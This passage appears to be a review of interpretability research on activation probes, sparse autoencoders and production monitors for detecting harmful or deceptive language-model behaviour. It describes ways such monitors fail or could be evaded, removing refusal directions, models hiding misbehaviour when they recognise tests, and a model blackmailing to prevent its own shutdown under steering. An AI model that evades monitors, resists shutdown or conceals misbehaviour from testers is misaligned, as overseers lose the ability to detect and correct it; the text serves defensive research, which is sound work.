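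The other method starts from an SAE with about 512,000 latents, of which 64 are active on an average token. It takes each latent's highest activity in the passage (max-pooling), keeps the 1,000 latents whose pooled values differ most between positive and negative examples, and trains a linear probe on them. The resulting probe also beat the plain probe on harassment, violence and wrong answers. For harassment, using just ten latents was competitive when labels were plentiful.

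Tillman and Mossing's further tests suggest that the SAE's benefit comes mainly from pooling across tokens, not from its nonlinear encoder. The probes did about as well on the latents' values before the encoder's activation function, which are plain weighted sums, as on the values after it. Most of the benefit disappeared when the probes read the SAE only at the last token. On film reviews, however, pooling did worse than a last-token probe when labels were scarce. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the last token already contains most of the sentiment and the other tokens mainly add noise.

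Pooling the raw activations did not help either, because taking the maximum of each entry can combine values from different tokens. Suppose a passage has two tokens with activations $(3, -2)$ and $(-1, 4)$, and harm lies along $(1, -1)$. The readouts are 5 for the first token and −5 for the second. Taking the maximum of each entry gives $(3, 4)$, a vector that neither token had, and the readout falls to −1. An SAE may have a separate latent for the harmful content, and taking the maximum of that latent across tokens would keep the first token's value of 5.

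Taking the maximum over tokens is also a nonlinear operation. It finds where in the passage a property occurs, but it does not help when no weighted sum can read the property at any token, as with the XORs and onion codes of earlier sections.

Attention-based probes also choose among tokens, but with learned weights. In its simplest form, such a probe gives a text with activations $h_1, h_2, \dots$ the score

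$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(w \cdot h_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot h_s}}$$

The vector $w$ reads the property, and $q$ determines which tokens count. Tillman and Mossing report that two research groups found benefits from such probes in 2025. Once the weights $a_t$ are fixed, the score is a weighted sum, so the gain probably comes, again, from the choice of tokens.

The softmax that produces these weights can dilute a single harmful token in a long text. If $q \cdot h_t$ is 5 higher for that token than for each of the others, the token gets $e^5 \approx 148$ times the weight of any one of them. That is 60% of the total weight in a text of 100 tokens, but only 0.15% in a text of 100,000. Taking a maximum instead of an average avoids this dilution.

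*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports this problem in monitors that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing probes that worked on short inputs did poorly on long ones, and new designs built around a maximum over tokens fixed much of that. The probes also needed varied training text to handle multi-turn conversations and attempts to get around the safeguards.

A polynomial probe, such as Lee and Kondor's quadratic one, could give more direct evidence about nonlinear codes. A useful comparison for deception or harm would give a linear and a quadratic probe the same tokens, pooling and labels, and would include the control tasks described earlier. If the quadratic probe then did clearly better, its advantage would be hard to explain by anything except its product terms.

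Combining prompted probing with an SAE did no better than the better of the two alone, and neither did combining a prompted probe with the model's own "Yes" or "No" answer. Tillman and Mossing take the similar performance as a sign that information stored only in the model's weights, which a question would bring out, may not help much with monitoring. They also take the success of probing as evidence that the model stores these concepts approximately linearly, across the tokens of a passage.

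The methods differed more when the test data changed. Tillman and Mossing trained monitors on English passages and tested them on other languages, then trained on conversations and tested on other text. Prompted probes generalised at least as well as plain last-token probes, while SAE probes generalised worse in two of the four cases. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports a similar result. The team had predicted that a probe built on a few interpretable latents would be more robust on new kinds of data, but this turned out to be mostly false.

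### Refusal: one direction or several?

Refusal is a useful test case because researchers can both detect it and change it. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that each of 13 open chat models had one direction that controlled whether it refused. Adding the direction made a model refuse harmless requests. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful ones. For a direction $v$ of length 1, removal means subtracting the activation's component along it:

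$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

Google DeepMind cites the claim as a good example of a hypothesis about a model's internals that makes a testable prediction.

One effective direction does not rule out others. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent directions that control refusal, as well as whole cones of them, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. A cone contains every mixture of a few directions with positive weights:

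$$r = \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_k v_k, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0$$

Removing one direction can change the effect of another, even when the two are at right angles, because later layers respond nonlinearly.

A single linear probe can work well for detecting refusal even if refusal occupies a cone of directions rather than just one. Suppose refusal can lie along any of five orthogonal directions. A probe along the middle of the cone they span has a component of $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$ along each, so it responds to all five, though less strongly to each than a probe along that direction would.

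The difference matters a lot to anyone trying to remove or protect refusal. If an activation lies along one of the five directions, removing the middle direction leaves 89% of the activation's length. A researcher who found the middle direction with a probe, deleted it and saw refusal continue might conclude that the model does not use linear directions for refusal, when it uses several.

### Detecting a behaviour and controlling it

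Even when a single direction detects a concept accurately, changing it may not change the model's behaviour. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes two transcoder latents that are active when an Anthropic model answers what colour grass is. Both fire on the word "green" and on similar texts, and both promote words for green. Suppressing one of them changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

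The latents differ in effect because they feed into different later latents. The one without an effect connects mostly to latents for colour codes in software. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing this latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. Both latents therefore detect green, but each affects only certain answers, so a test on one prompt would have shown only one latent's effect.

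Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of similar-looking latents, each containing one that could steer the model on a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.457 when given only the texts that most activate each latent. Its score improved to 0.381 with the addition of a list of the later latents each one influences, and to 0.355 with the addition of the words each latent promotes. The usual descriptions of what a latent detects are evidently of little use for predicting what it controls, and its connections are only somewhat more useful.

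Goel and colleagues found the same pattern for latents related to desperation. In a fictional scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 could prevent its own shutdown by blackmailing somebody, and it normally recognised the test and refused. Strengthening one of the latents made it blackmail, but strengthening the other candidates did not, even though some looked almost the same judging by the texts that activated them. The researchers think that the effective latent is connected to acting on desperation and the others to describing it. A monitor built on one of the others might therefore raise a false alarm over a novel that describes desperation.

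A trained probe can have the same defect if it picks up something that only accompanies the behaviour in its training data. Suppose a model stores harm along one direction, which it uses to decide whether to refuse, and informal tone along a perpendicular one. In the training data, every harmful request is informal and has the values $(1, 3)$ along these directions, while every harmless request is formal and has $(0, 0)$. The simplest probe uses the difference between the two averages as its direction, which is $(0.32, 0.95)$ after scaling to length 1, and puts the threshold halfway between them, at 1.58.

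| Request | Harm | Tone | Probe's score | Flagged? | Harm left after removing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, informal | 1 | 3 | 3.16 | yes | 0 |
| Harmless, formal | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| Harmful, formal | 1 | 0 | 0.32 | no | 0.9 |
| Harmless, informal | 0 | 3 | 2.85 | yes | −0.9 |

The probe correctly classifies the top two rows, which are like its training data, and gets the other two wrong. Steering could hide this defect, because adding enough of the probe's direction also adds some harm. Removing the direction exposes it, because a formal harmful request keeps 90% of its harm component and the model would still refuse. The model in this example stores harm linearly. A probe along the harm direction alone would get all four rows right, and so would a probe trained on examples of all four kinds.

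A monitor can still rely on a correlate if it always accompanies the behaviour. Removal tests are essential only if the goal is to change the behaviour. But accuracy on one dataset is not enough to determine how far the correlation extends.

### Three reasons for a missed case

A monitor might miss a deceptive answer because the model does not store deception linearly, because the probe learned a correlate of deception rather than deception itself, or because the probe's training examples lacked the kind of deception that occurred. Each of these problems has different symptoms and needs a different response.

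| Reason for the miss | What researchers would observe | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| No linear code for the property | The linear probe fails even on familiar data with many labels, while a nonlinear probe succeeds there and fails on the controls | A nonlinear probe, or different labels, as in Othello |
| The probe learned a correlate | Accuracy is high, then drops on examples that separate the property from what usually accompanies it | Training examples that separate them |
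| The real behaviour was absent from the examples | Every available test looks good, but the probe fails in use | More realistic examples, or methods that need no labels |

There is little evidence that the properties safety researchers have tested lack a linear code. Linear probes usually do well on data like their training set, so some weighted sum of the activations must track the property or a close correlate of it. But this evidence covers only properties that someone thought to label. A narrower property hidden within the broad label "deceptive", such as one particular form of deception, could still have a nonlinear code.

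Correlates are a much better documented problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of the basic limits of probes: they detect correlations in activations, not necessarily the variables the model uses. The probes that flagged benign but harmful-sounding prompts had this problem, and the probe for wrong answers may have it too, if it only detects how obscure a question is. A nonlinear probe would not solve this, because its greater capacity means it can pick up even more of the accidental differences between two sets of examples.

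Missing examples are the hardest of these problems to notice, because the test data often come from the same source as the training data. Google DeepMind describes a hypothetical lie detector that works only when a model admits to itself that it should lie. The detector would get a top score on a benchmark made of such cases but miss strategic deception in which the model makes no such admission.

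Models that recognise tests make good examples even scarcer. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become better at noticing tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The original runs therefore contained no examples of this misbehaviour for training a probe. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not do better, despite the work put into them.

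Even a realistic set of examples may not stay representative. Tillman and Mossing point out that existing tests do not cover models with a strong incentive to deceive their monitors. More generally, training that pressures a model to look harmless could make its activations harder to read.

### How developers use monitors

A probe reads activations that the model produces anyway, so running it on every token takes almost no extra compute. Companies therefore use probes as a first filter. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's internal use of its models, with activation probes as "Layer 0". The next layers are a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and people respond to the findings.

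In a system like this, the reviewer can remove many of the probe's false alarms. In the example of a million responses, it would have to read only about 10,000. But if the reviewer receives only what the probe flags, it cannot catch a deceptive response that the probe missed. A first filter should therefore have a low threshold, which produces more false alarms but fewer misses. The Gemini study also found that pairing probes with a prompted language model gave good accuracy while using little compute.

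For monitoring without such a chain, Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probing if a developer can run the second pass, and otherwise an SAE probe if the developer has already trained an SAE. They also report that a smaller model trained for moderation matched or slightly exceeded their best probes, though its training set was different and larger. If a developer can train and run such a model for each kind of harm, probes on the large model may add little. Probes are more useful for catching a capable model's own misbehaviour, because the text alone may not reveal it.

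In prompted probing, the model that produced a suspicious answer also processes the question about it, so a deceptive model might recognise the question and hide its deception. A plain probe avoids this risk because it only reads activations from the original run. Tillman and Mossing think their results on wrong answers show that this is not yet a problem. Their conclusion depends on the probes having detected the model's own knowledge of its errors, but the obscurity of the questions may partly explain the results.

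Researchers can build a detector from neurons without labels. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a similarity search choose neurons using the texts that activate them, automatic descriptions of them, and the words that the Jacobian lens associates with their outputs. The chosen neurons usually did worse than trained classifiers, but generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. They are therefore a reasonable starting point for a new kind of harm, before anyone has collected examples. As with labelled probes, somebody still has to decide what to look for.

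They can also show a harm that a behavioural test misses. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped to show how. The models' poor scores on hacking questions would have suggested that the knowledge was gone.

Newer tools describe activations in sentences, so nobody has to choose a property in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, produces an estimate $\hat{h}$ of the activation from the description alone. Training rewards a small difference between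 $h$ and $\hat{h}$, so the description has to contain information about the activation.

Anthropic used this method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The auditors could not have learned this from its text, and they confirmed it with other methods. On a benchmark in which automated agents must work out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, those with the descriptions did better than those without.

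Like any strong nonlinear probe, a verbalizer could infer something from an activation that the original model never computed. Nothing in the training explicitly rewards descriptions for being readable or true. If the two copies consistently used a false phrase for some pattern in the activation, the reconstruction would be just as good as with a true one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless find that the descriptions become more informative as training continues.

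Such tools have become more necessary because models can do more without writing down their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The team also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
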